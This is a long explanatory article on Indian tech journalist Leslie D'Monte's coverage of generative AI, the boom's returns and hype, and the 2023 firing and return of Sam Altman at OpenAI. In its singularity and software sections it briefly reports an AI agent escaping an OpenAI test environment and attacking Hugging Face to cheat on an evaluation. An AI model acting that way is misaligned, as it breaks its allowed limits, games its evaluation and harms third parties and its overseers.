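# Leslie D'Monte on OpenAI, the generative AI boom and the 2023 Sam Altman board crisis

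## Who is Leslie D'Monte, and what was he covering?

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and science, most prominently for the business newspaper Mint. Since late 2022 he has written and broadcast about generative AI, which is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound or code on request. He has also covered OpenAI, the San Francisco company whose chatbot ChatGPT made that technology famous. He co-wrote the book *AI Rising* (2023). He was covering technology in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

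### Career and present roles

D'Monte began as a crime reporter, filing stories on typewriters, according to Mint's *Three decades of tech journalism* (2025), a podcast episode in which he looks back on his career. He then worked in the Indian technology press (Express Computer, Chip magazine, ZDNet) when a first email address cost ₹15,000 and NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade body, was just getting established. By the time ChatGPT appeared, he had seen several waves of technology promoted with large promises.

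In 2010–11 he held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in a programme that gives working journalists time to study science. Knight Science Journalism's *Class of 2011* lists him among twelve fellows, as a "National Technology Editor" in Mumbai. Mint later introduced him on its podcasts as Senior Associate Editor, though that title may also be out of date.

On 8 August 2025 Mint announced that D'Monte was stepping down from the newspaper and from Mint Techcetra, its weekly technology podcast. Play Podcasts' *Mint Techcetra*, a catalogue of the show's episodes, lists him as opening a new season with his colleague Shouvik Das on 21 November 2025, and last lists him on 16 February 2026. Of the three episodes from March 2026, two list another host, Nelson John, and the third lists no one. In his short profile on the newsletter platform Substack, as of August 2026,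 D'Monte describes himself as a writer "with stints at top media houses" who hosts podcasts and the Mint newsletter, and he gives no staff title. Most likely, he left the staff in 2025 and has continued to work for Mint from outside. The newsletter is probably his most current role. The podcast's general description still lists him as Senior Associate Editor, but that text may predate his departure.

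D'Monte covers a wide range of technology. The publisher's page for D'Monte and Kolla's *AI Rising* (2023) lists his subjects, which include AI, blockchain, quantum computing, genetics, solar power and electric vehicles, and also mentions that he curates technology events and moderates panels. He has also given a TEDx talk. In a single winter, his Techcetra episodes covered an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, India's new data protection law, the transfer of a government rocket to private manufacturers, a home-grown microprocessor and Samsung's folding phone. Nearly all of the episodes discuss AI, usually in relation to India. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok ran into trouble over sexual images, D'Monte and Das discussed how Indian obscenity law applied and whether the platform or the user should be held responsible. In February 2026 they discussed how anyone would enforce a new Indian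 rule that gives platforms two hours to remove deepfakes and intimate images posted without consent.

OpenAI was one of many subjects D'Monte covered, and he wrote about it from a distance, for readers in Indian business. The book's publisher says it is meant for students, entrepreneurs, policymakers, senior executives and investors. Such readers mostly want to know whether a technology works, what it costs and whether it will take jobs. They are less interested in the internal politics of a laboratory in California, unless those politics threaten a product they have bought.

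### What he writes, and whose opinion it is

D'Monte produces news reports, interviews, explainers and newsletter commentary, and his own opinion enters each to a different degree.

By convention, a news report mostly leaves out the reporter's own opinions. The reporter chooses the facts and their order, and attributes judgements to people or companies. If an analyst in one of D'Monte's news reports predicts that OpenAI will dominate its market, that is the analyst's view, and it shows only that D'Monte thought the prediction worth printing.

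Interviews need more care, because the most quotable lines usually come from the guest. D'Monte and Jayanth N. Kolla, co-founder of the research and consulting firm Convergence Catalyst and his co-author on the book *AI Rising*, hosted a weekly Mint podcast of the same name. It was billed as a series of conversations with students, academics, business leaders, policymakers, lawyers, artists, gamers and scientists. The hosts' questions give some idea of what they doubted or wanted explained, but the answers are the views of the guests, many of whom have something to sell.

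An explainer describes how something works, so it is weaker evidence of D'Monte's opinions than an argued column. He is still writing in his own voice, and his judgement shows in the claims he makes without attribution and the weaknesses he thinks a beginner should hear about.

Newsletter commentary is the most opinionated of the four and the hardest to attribute to one person. *Mint Tech & AI*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists two editions a week, Transformer on Mondays and Tech Talk on Fridays, and three individual writers: D'Monte, Jas Bardia and Das. The commentary often uses "we". Mint's *The full-stack AI strategy has a Jenga problem*, an issue from mid-2026, refers to what "we argued" in earlier editions and contends that companies now trying to own everything from chips to consumer devices may eventually lose to specialists. Because the issue has no byline, that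 opinion can be attributed to Mint but not to D'Monte.

Even a signed issue would contain several people's views. Mint's *Inside the AI frenzy* (2025), a year-end review of AI spending, includes a denial by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI is in a bubble. Huang has an interest in denying it, since Nvidia earns nearly nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres. The review also includes a warning from the research firm Gartner that companies would abandon 30% of their generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. Only the advice that follows is the newsletter's own view: "The technology should follow the problem, not the other way around."

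It is also hard to tell which remarks on the podcasts are D'Monte's. Mint's summary of the Grok episode opens with a quoted remark that the matter is one of respecting the law, not of morality. It is unclear from the summary which of the two hosts said this. D'Monte may not appear in every Techcetra episode either. In some, Nelson John interviews executives from IBM and other companies, with no sign of D'Monte.

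### The technology and the boom

Older AI systems mostly sort and predict. A bank's system might label a payment as normal or suspicious, and an email filter might label a message as junk. Generative AI also draws on past data, but Al Arabiya's explainer *What is Generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT?* (2023) says it creates new content instead of simply categorising or identifying existing material. The user types a request in ordinary language and receives an essay, a picture or working code.

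Generative AI tools for text use large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually followed more likely. Over an enormous number of corrections, the model picks up grammar, style and a good deal of factual knowledge. To write an answer, it repeatedly predicts what could come next, chooses a fragment and adds it to the text. Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation* describes ChatGPT in these terms, as a program with a straightforward job whose results read convincingly, and eerily, like human writing. This kind of prediction favors plausible text, which is often but not always true, so these systems can state falsehoods as fluently as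 facts.

OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has no settled definition. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, written for IBM by Bergmann and Downie (2024), uses a stricter definition, under which AI must match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. A system could outdo people at law, medicine and programming and still fail that definition because it lacked some obscure skill. Proposed tests also vary widely. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must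 walk into a stranger's home and work out how to make coffee. Both require a body, which most later definitions do not.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gained its first million users in five days, according to Business Insider's *ChatGPT and Generative AI* (2023). The blurb for D'Monte and Kolla's book puts the total at more than 100 million within two months. These figures imply that growth sped up, from about 200,000 new users a day in the first five days to an average of more than 1.6 million a day over the two months. They count people who tried a free product and don't measure how many found it useful or would pay for it.

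Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Google responded with one named Bard. By March 2023, Al Arabiya was calling generative AI a buzzword and describing a rush by Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to launch products that they believed would change the nature of work. D'Monte was reporting on a technology that almost anyone could try, and on large companies that were committing money to it before there was much evidence of what it did for a business.

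### How OpenAI worked before November 2023

OpenAI, the company at the centre of the boom, had an unusual legal form. Altman, Musk and other Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded it as a nonprofit in 2015 and pledged $1 billion towards building AGI. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reports that only about $130 million of it arrived, by OpenAI's own account. Computing power and skilled researchers cost far more than that.

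In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Under this capped-profit structure, investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion. A later rule change let this generous cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years if the increases compound. But investors had no assurance of seeing any profit soon, because OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all of it until it had built AGI.

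OpenAI did not intend AGI to earn a financial return, and its licence to Microsoft covered only "pre-AGI" technology. The nonprofit's board had the sole power to determine whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. This made the loose definition of AGI commercially important. Experts could not agree how to test for AGI, but a vote by a handful of directors could in principle have put OpenAI's most valuable system beyond the reach of Microsoft, its largest investor.

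Microsoft was that investor. It had committed more than $10 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board. At most start-ups, the main backers sit on the board and can help remove a chief executive they have lost faith in, or protect one they like. OpenAI's charter instead tasked its directors with representing the interests of "humanity". According to The Economist, the purpose was to let OpenAI resist investors who might prefer a quick profit to AGI for everyone later on.

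Microsoft was among the arrangement's admirers. At a conference in Paris on 10 November 2023, its president, Brad Smith, asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a for-profit company completely controlled by one human being. The second option was a dig at Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. Smith did not mention that a nonprofit board might use its control in a way that its commercial partner neither expected nor wanted.

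OpenAI's bylaws, dating from January 2016, let a majority of the directors add or remove members, so the board chose its own successors. The first tax filings list three directors: Altman, Musk and an employee, Chris Clark. By 2019, after Musk had left in a feud with Altman over OpenAI's direction, the board had eight members, and by 2022 it had six. In the autumn of 2023, three of the six were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. A majority took four votes, so the independents needed only one of the founders to join them.

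## Where did D'Monte see a gap between AI hype and reality?

In his signed articles on AI hype, D'Monte tends to start from a large claim about AI and ask whether it is true. The Mint newsletter, which lists him among its writers, has looked more closely at whether companies that buy generative AI get any return and whether the firms building it are spending too much. Doubts about what AI could do have held up less well than doubts about what it earns, because by late 2026 AI systems had exceeded most forecasts while their effect on the wider economy was still small.

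### GPT-4 and the talk of thinking machines

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one that had launched ChatGPT, and some people suggested that it would make machines sentient or able to think like humans. D'Monte (2023) asked whether this was true in *Will GPT-4 Make Machines Think Like Humans?*, published in Mint on 16 March. He quoted two admirers to explain the excitement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had called GPT-4 "humanity's butterfly", which people had fed with billions of nuggets of understanding. Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, had written that GPT-4 could now apply to Stanford as a student.

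Neither remark answers the question in the headline. An admissions test measures whether answers are right, not whether a system reached them as a person would, and it has no bearing on sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences.

D'Monte himself was fairly generous to GPT-4. He called it the most advanced language model, which was reasonable at the time, and said it "can learn and comprehend". With that second description, he accepted much of what the headline calls into question. GPT-4 learned during training, but its internal numbers then stayed fixed while people used it, so it did not go on learning from each conversation as a human assistant would. People were still arguing about whether it comprehended anything. He also noted that only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4, so most of his readers could not check the praise for themselves.

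Two months later, on 20 May, D'Monte (2023) interviewed Rigvinath Chevala, chief technology officer of the analytics firm Evalueserve, in *Generative AI can be seen; it's more cool than traditional AI*. D'Monte first asked about people who were both overawed by these tools and scared of them. The headline quotes Chevala, and his remark helps explain why expectations rose so fast. Anyone can watch ChatGPT write a poem, while a bank's customers never see its fraud filter work, even though the filter may save more money than a chatbot does. It is easy to overestimate a machine after seeing it do one impressive thing. Chevala also talked about jobs and how companies could use the tools safely, speaking as an executive whose firm works for corporate clients.

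### *AI Rising*

D'Monte and Kolla's 272-page book came out on 20 June 2023, at the height of this excitement. Its publisher, Jaico, advertised it with the line "the long, harsh winter is over". An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall because people are disappointed with the technology, and the field has been through more than one. In the blurb, Jaico also asks whether AI will take the reader's job or even become self-aware. It leaves both questions open and promises readers enough information to form their own opinion.

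A review on the blog Me and My Bookshelf describes D'Monte and Kolla's book as a survey for beginners that weighs AI's pros and cons. Its four parts use case studies, anecdotes and deliberately simple language. The Indian material covers practical uses in farming, healthcare, online shopping and crowd management, which mostly have little to do with chatbots. The book also covers job prospects, security and personal information. The reviewer, who had received a free copy, found the passages on AI surpassing human abilities unsettling.

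Surpassing humans is different from the self-awareness mentioned in the blurb, since a chess program can beat every human player without being aware of anything. According to the review, the authors took the possibility of very capable machines seriously in 2023, when it would have been easy to treat it as science fiction. The reviewer does not report how likely they thought it was or how soon they expected it.

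### A worked example: the singularity

The clearest case to follow from claim to outcome is Elon Musk's declaration that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". D'Monte (2025) opened *Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?*, published on 25 February 2025, with "If Elon Musk is to be believed", neither endorsing nor rejecting the claim. He explained that an event horizon is the outer edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing can escape, including light. The AI singularity, he wrote, is when AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable technological growth, and it is "known as artificial general intelligence or AGI".

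This last step conflates AGI with the singularity. AGI is a level of ability, and the singularity might follow from it if very able machines sped up the invention of still better ones. AGI could arrive without a singularity, for instance if the supply of chips and electricity held progress to an ordinary pace. Still, D'Monte's definition is useful because one can check both whether AI has surpassed human intelligence and whether technology has begun to grow rapidly and unpredictably.

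Musk's metaphor implied that the change was already irreversible in early 2025. That is hard to test, since an astronaut crossing the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the time. Later events are easier to examine.

AI's abilities certainly grew rapidly, and most people failed to predict it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, a period that covers most of the time since D'Monte's article. The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he also guessed too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard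 mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

People still dispute whether AI has surpassed human intelligence. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same on X. Fortune (2026) connected the remarks to an incident from the previous week. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and reached the internet. It then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Some people called the incident a marketing stunt.

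Academics pushed back within days in the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026). So did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that AI has advanced a great deal on some and much less on others, and that there may never be a single moment to point to. He adds that Musk had promised AGI by 2025 and was wrong.

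Marcus's point about unevenness is good, and a score of 94% in mathematics does not refute it. He also expects no singularity this decade, but his case for that is weaker. Todd's review gives little reason to trust forecasts that assume slow progress.

The economy has changed much less than the test scores. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces, by about 0.3%. The gain is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips, which count towards other countries' output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, Furman puts the total at about 0.6%. He calls the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

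D'Monte was right to qualify Musk's claim with an "if", because many of Musk's predicted dates have slipped. But a reader who dismissed the claim because of that "if" would have been badly prepared for how the technology developed over the next 18 months.

### What companies got for their money

The newsletter's fullest discussion of business returns is its December 2025 year-end review of AI spending. The review has no byline and appeared four months after D'Monte left, so its judgements are Mint's and not necessarily his. It cites conflicting studies on whether generative AI and agents are delivering returns.

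Mint cites an October 2025 study from the Wharton business school in which 75% of large US firms already reported a return on their AI spending. Two-thirds of them were spending more than $5 million a year on generative AI. But the firm Greyhound Research found that 64% of Indian organisations had scaled up less than half of their AI trials. In an MIT study, 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return, despite $30–40 billion of investment.

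The MIT figure was one of the most repeated AI statistics of 2025, and the podcaster Robert Wiblin argues that most people who repeated it had misread it. By Wiblin's account, 80% of the companies surveyed had never tried a custom AI tool. Of those that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a demanding standard. On those figures, five of every 100 companies succeeded, and 80 of the other 95 had never run a trial.

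Wiblin also points out that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools such as ChatGPT, and that the people behind the study were developing or selling the kind of product it recommends. He calls the 95% claim "100% wrong", which is a bit too strong, because three-quarters of the companies that ran a trial had not succeeded within six months, and a cautious finance director would want to know that. But Mint's readers would have concluded that nearly every company had tried generative AI and got nothing for it, which the study did not find.

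Wharton's result also calls for caution, because executives who have approved a large budget have a reason to report that it is paying off. The MIT study used a stricter test and looked at custom tools. Both results can be true if staff get everyday help from a chatbot while the company's own AI projects stall. Mint does report the MIT study's argument that the gains go to individuals and don't reach the balance sheet. Furman's estimate for the whole US economy, a year later, fits that reading.

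### Code that nobody ships

Mint was blunter about software, concluding in a review that "fully autonomous developers cannot yet be trusted". The review accepted that AI agents can write and fix code in minutes, but warned that they invent things, overlook basic errors and sometimes disrupt the systems they are supposed to improve. Its main evidence was a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI tools than without them.

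A randomised trial is stronger evidence than a survey because chance decides who gets the tool, but this one was small. It followed 16 experienced developers using early-2025 tools on software they already knew well. The trial was fair evidence that AI could slow experts down but weaker evidence about other programmers, and it was going out of date by the time Mint cited it.

A later study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match either. These results fit Mint's broader warning about the gap between fast code and business value, but not its suggestion that AI slows teams down.

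The concern about trust has also changed since then. Mint worried about agents making mistakes, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face seven months later skillfully did something nobody wanted. A company that had prepared only for bugs would not have been ready for it.

### Is it a bubble?

The same review raises the question of whether the surge in spending signals a bubble or another AI winter. *AI Rising*, which went on sale two and a half years earlier, had declared the AI winter over. The review also presents critics' argument about circular investment. According to Mint, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Nvidia would take a stake in it reportedly worth up to $100 billion, while the two companies developed huge data centres full of Nvidia's chips. If a supplier funds its own customer, it pays for part of its own sales, and demand looks stronger than it is.

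Against this, Mint quotes JP Morgan researchers who compared the boom with the dot-com years, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. At the peak, only about 7% of that cable was in use, while data centres in 2025 were running at close to 80% of capacity. The researchers thought the near-term risk of overbuilding was limited, though they left open how long the expensive equipment would stay useful. Mint itself warns that heavy spending could squeeze profits and that a change of mood among investors could bring down share prices. It does not say whether there is a bubble.

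Demand has since grown faster than the figures in the review suggested. Mint credits ChatGPT with more than a million users, which must be a slip, since ChatGPT passed that number in its first week. It also cites a forecast by the data firm Sensor Tower that generative AI apps could bring in over $10 billion by 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July of that year. (Sensor Tower was counting apps, while Todd counts everything the two companies sell.)

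This makes one kind of bubble, in which nobody wants the product, less likely. But revenue is not profit, so it does not show that the investment will pay off. Gartner expected the world to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on AI in 2025 alone.

### False facts and Indian realities

In January 2026 the newsletter turned to unreliable output in *What should we do when AI starts believing its own fiction?* Neha Kumari reposted the issue's opening on the trade site Telecom Live. The issue warns that even experts can miss a language model's invented facts, known as hallucinations, when the text is outside their own subject. The deeper problem it raises is that AI now produces some of the books, code, research papers and web pages that developers use to train models. For example, a model might invent a court case, and a careless website might publish it. The next model could then learn the case from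 that website and repeat it, and a user who checked would find apparent confirmation.

The mechanism is plausible, and its effect is worst for obscure facts that few people check. It has not held back progress overall, judging by scores in mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to detect.

A month later the newsletter applied the same scepticism to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which the organisers had extended to six days. Reletter lists that issue under the title *India AI Summit: Ops need to match Optics*. The year-end review gives some idea of the gap in scale between India's AI effort and America's. The Indian government had bought 38,000 specialised AI chips and was offering them to domestic firms at subsidised rates. At $40,000 each, the top price Mint quotes for a leading Nvidia model, they would have cost about $1.5 billion. OpenAI and its partners were planning to spend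 $500 billion on Stargate, their American data-centre project.

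## What did D'Monte write about the firing and return of Sam Altman?

D'Monte's only known signed article from the board crisis is about whether countries such as India should build their own language models. He is not known to have judged the board's decision or written about OpenAI's later governance in any signed piece, though he may have discussed both in a newsletter or on a podcast.

### Five days in November 2023

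On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) described the company as a $29 billion start-up. According to Raconteur, Sutskever and the three independent directors told Altman of the decision, which means the independents had found the fourth vote they needed. Brockman lost his board seat and quit in protest.

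Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Hagey (2023) reported in *Investors try to get Altman back* that Altman wanted a new board and governance structure if he returned, and was also discussing a new company with former OpenAI staff. The board instead hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, with Altman to run what Fortune (2023) described as a new advanced AI research team.

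On Monday 20 November, almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The Indian magazine Open put the number of signatures at more than 700. Microsoft's offer made the threat more credible because Altman had somewhere to take the employees. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, said publicly the same day that he regretted his part in it.

The two sides reached an agreement in principle overnight on 21–22 November. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman would return under a new three-member board: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. A week later OpenAI formally reinstated Altman and gave Murati and Brockman their old jobs back. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board, according to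 Mint's *Microsoft Joins OpenAI Board, Altman Officially Back As CEO* (2023).

### D'Monte on India, Altman and Nadella

Mint published D'Monte's (2023) *Govts should access the best tech, not reinvent the wheel* on the Monday of the staff revolt. D'Monte reported a warning from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that countries trying to build large language models from scratch may fall behind. The advice in the headline is a quotation from Nadella.

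Nadella had an obvious interest in giving this advice. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, so a government that decided against training its own model was a likely customer. He may still have been right. Training a model means paying for chips, electricity and scarce researchers for months before anyone knows how good the result will be, and by then the leading companies may have released something better.

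D'Monte opened with a remark by Altman that had annoyed many people in India earlier that year. Rajan Anandan, managing director of the investment firm Peak XV Partners and a former head of Google India, had asked Altman about Indian start-ups building models like OpenAI's. Altman called the attempt "hopeless".

D'Monte dated the exchange to May 2023, but it took place in June. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) covered Altman's appearance in India on Wednesday 7 June. Zee News dated the remark to Thursday 8 June, and by 9 June an Indian technology executive, CP Gurnani, had replied on Twitter with "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED".

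Analytics Drift quotes Anandan as asking what three very good engineers with $10 million each, rather than $100 million, could build. According to DailyAI, Altman answered that they shouldn't try to compete with OpenAI and that it was their job to try anyway. He later complained that people had taken his reply out of context, since the question was about competing on $10 million.

That defence was fair, and D'Monte printed it, but the article had introduced the remark as a comment on "India's attempt" to develop a tool like ChatGPT. This makes it sound like a judgment on the whole country. During the same visit, Altman had said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea".

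After the clarification, D'Monte added his own argument that India would have to buy graphics processing units (GPUs) and pay for cloud services. Large language models typically need GPUs made with a process below 10 nanometres. India had no factory for such chips, and the one it was planning would use a 40-nanometre process. (A smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more circuitry onto a chip.)

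The lack of a chip factory doesn't show that India could not build a model, since OpenAI had none either and trained its models on Microsoft's computers. D'Monte correctly identified a problem of cost and dependence. The Indian government later bought the 38,000 chips that Mint counted in its 2025 review.

Altman later changed his mind about cost. In Mint's *AI belongs to everybody* (2025), an interview with no byline, he said he had made his earlier comments when the most advanced models were "super-expensive" to make. He now thought developers could make them for much less, and predicted that India "will build great models". About a fortnight earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, and its claims of low costs had shaken technology shares. Altman also had a commercial reason to be polite, since India had become OpenAI's second-largest market.

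Nadella's position also changed, or at least became more detailed. When D'Monte interviewed him during a visit to India, Nadella stressed the value of language models built specifically for the country. D'Monte (2024), in *Tech is only as good as what it does next*, also quoted him as saying that India had been a big user of earlier technologies and was now a developer. As evidence, Nadella cited India's 13.2 million developers on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, second only to about 20 million in the United States. A GitHub account shows that someone writes software, but not that they have the money and skill to train a large model.

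D'Monte's introduction to the interview lists its main subjects as human oversight of AI projects, Indian language models, regulation and the need to create new value. It does not list OpenAI's board, although Nadella had been at the centre of the crisis less than three months earlier.

On the same visit, Microsoft announced that the Indian start-up Sarvam AI would bring its voice model for Indian languages to Azure, according to Microsoft's *Satya Nadella's India Visit 2024* (2024). This fell between building everything at home and renting a finished American product. Building a voice model for Indian languages is also a much smaller undertaking than building a rival to ChatGPT, so it does not refute what Altman told Anandan. In Outlook Business' *India Should Design LLMs That Are 10 Times Cheaper*, Nadella suggested a more ambitious target, which was for India to find a way to do for $1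 billion what the big companies had spent tens of billions on.

The crisis was the best argument against Nadella's original advice. A government that had built public services on OpenAI's models would not have known that Monday whether the company would have any staff left by Friday. Microsoft could probably have kept the services running, but the government would have had no say in it. D'Monte is not known to have made this argument, though it follows easily from his point that India would depend on other people's chips and cloud services.

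### Mint's column on the board, by Rahul Matthan

D'Monte did not write Mint's strong opinion column about the board or its explainer on the firing. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, wrote the column, *The OpenAI saga puts tech governance in the spotlight* (Matthan, 2023). It appeared on 29 November, and he later posted the full text as *Governing the Governors*. D'Monte's colleague Das wrote the explainer, *The Way Out* (Das, 2023), which compared Altman with other founders forced out of their companies.

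Matthan argued that most coverage had focused on the staff, Microsoft or Altman and had missed the most lasting damage. OpenAI's directors were supposed to be a safeguard. They could stop the company if they thought its course would lead to harm, even if investors lost money, and they did not have to explain themselves. Matthan asked readers to suppose that Altman had been working on something dangerous and had hidden it. The directors would then have been right to sack him, yet "a weekend's worth of protests" brought him back.

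He concluded from this that private companies cannot police themselves on matters this important, even with a nonprofit board in charge. He wanted a system that could withstand commercial pressure and did not let one organisation control AI. He suggested a possible model in India's "techno-legal" approach to digital public infrastructure, the shared systems behind services such as digital identity and payments. In this approach, designers build legal rules into the software. For example, a data-sharing system might release a customer's bank records only if it has a record of the customer's consent.

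The weak point in Matthan's thought experiment is that the staff rebelled against a board that had given them almost no reasons. If the directors had published evidence of a hidden danger, many of those 700 people might not have signed, so the board's silence may have done as much damage as its structure.

But this objection does not resolve his worry. The directors still had their legal powers on the Monday, and they gave way because a company with no employees was not worth controlling. No bylaw can stop staff from leaving for an investor's laboratory. A regulator would have been in a stronger position, because it could have applied the same rules to Microsoft. Someone quoted in a WIRED report, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, said that if the board was powerless, exposing the fact was "probably a good thing".

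Matthan's proposed remedy is less convincing. Software can check whether a customer has consented, because the answer is yes or no, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release.

### Why the board fired Altman

On his first day, Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Many people had first assumed that the dispute was about safety.

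Reports then emerged about Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI research project. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters story, based on two sources, that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The system could reportedly solve some mathematics problems at primary-school level, and some at OpenAI saw this as a step towards AGI.

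The evidence that Q* caused the firing is thin. According to the passage quoted by Synthedia, Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one factor in a longer list of grievances. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* reports that another anonymous source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the decision. The researchers' reported excitement about school mathematics looks more reasonable now that AI is so strong at the subject, but this isn't evidence that the letter led to the firing.

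In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review that OpenAI had commissioned. Its lawyers interviewed directors, executives and other witnesses and went through 30,000 documents. They found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause the firing, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the lawyers attributed it to a "loss of trust". The new directors said they had full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board.

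Toner described that loss of trust two months later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes her accusing Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single case, but she said the repetition over years persuaded all four directors.

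Keach Hagey, who had reported on the investors' efforts that weekend, added details in a 2025 book. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Mint's readers could not have known about this Indian connection to the crisis when they read Nadella's advice to governments to use the best available technology.

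Hagey writes that Murati had told directors of her doubts about Altman, and that she, Toner and Sutskever began documenting his behaviour. This makes Toner's story more credible, because Murati and Sutskever were senior executives who worked with Altman. According to an extract from another book, *Empire of AI*, quoted on Slashdot, Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

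These accounts are more consistent with the law firm's findings than they first appear. Toner complained that Altman had misled the board about safety procedures, not that a particular product was dangerous. A board cannot oversee safety with false information, and the board's original statement had said that Altman's lack of candour hindered its work. Still, the former directors have their own reputations to defend. When Toner and McCauley accused Altman in The Economist of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", OpenAI's current board rejected the charge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

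### OpenAI's structure since the crisis

After the firing, investors were reportedly reluctant to leave a nonprofit board in control. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated duty to benefit society. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would own shares in this company. The company would run OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would work on charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

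Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Other AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI, were already public benefit corporations, but Fortune (2025) noted that only OpenAI's would answer to a nonprofit's board. Altman admitted that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company".

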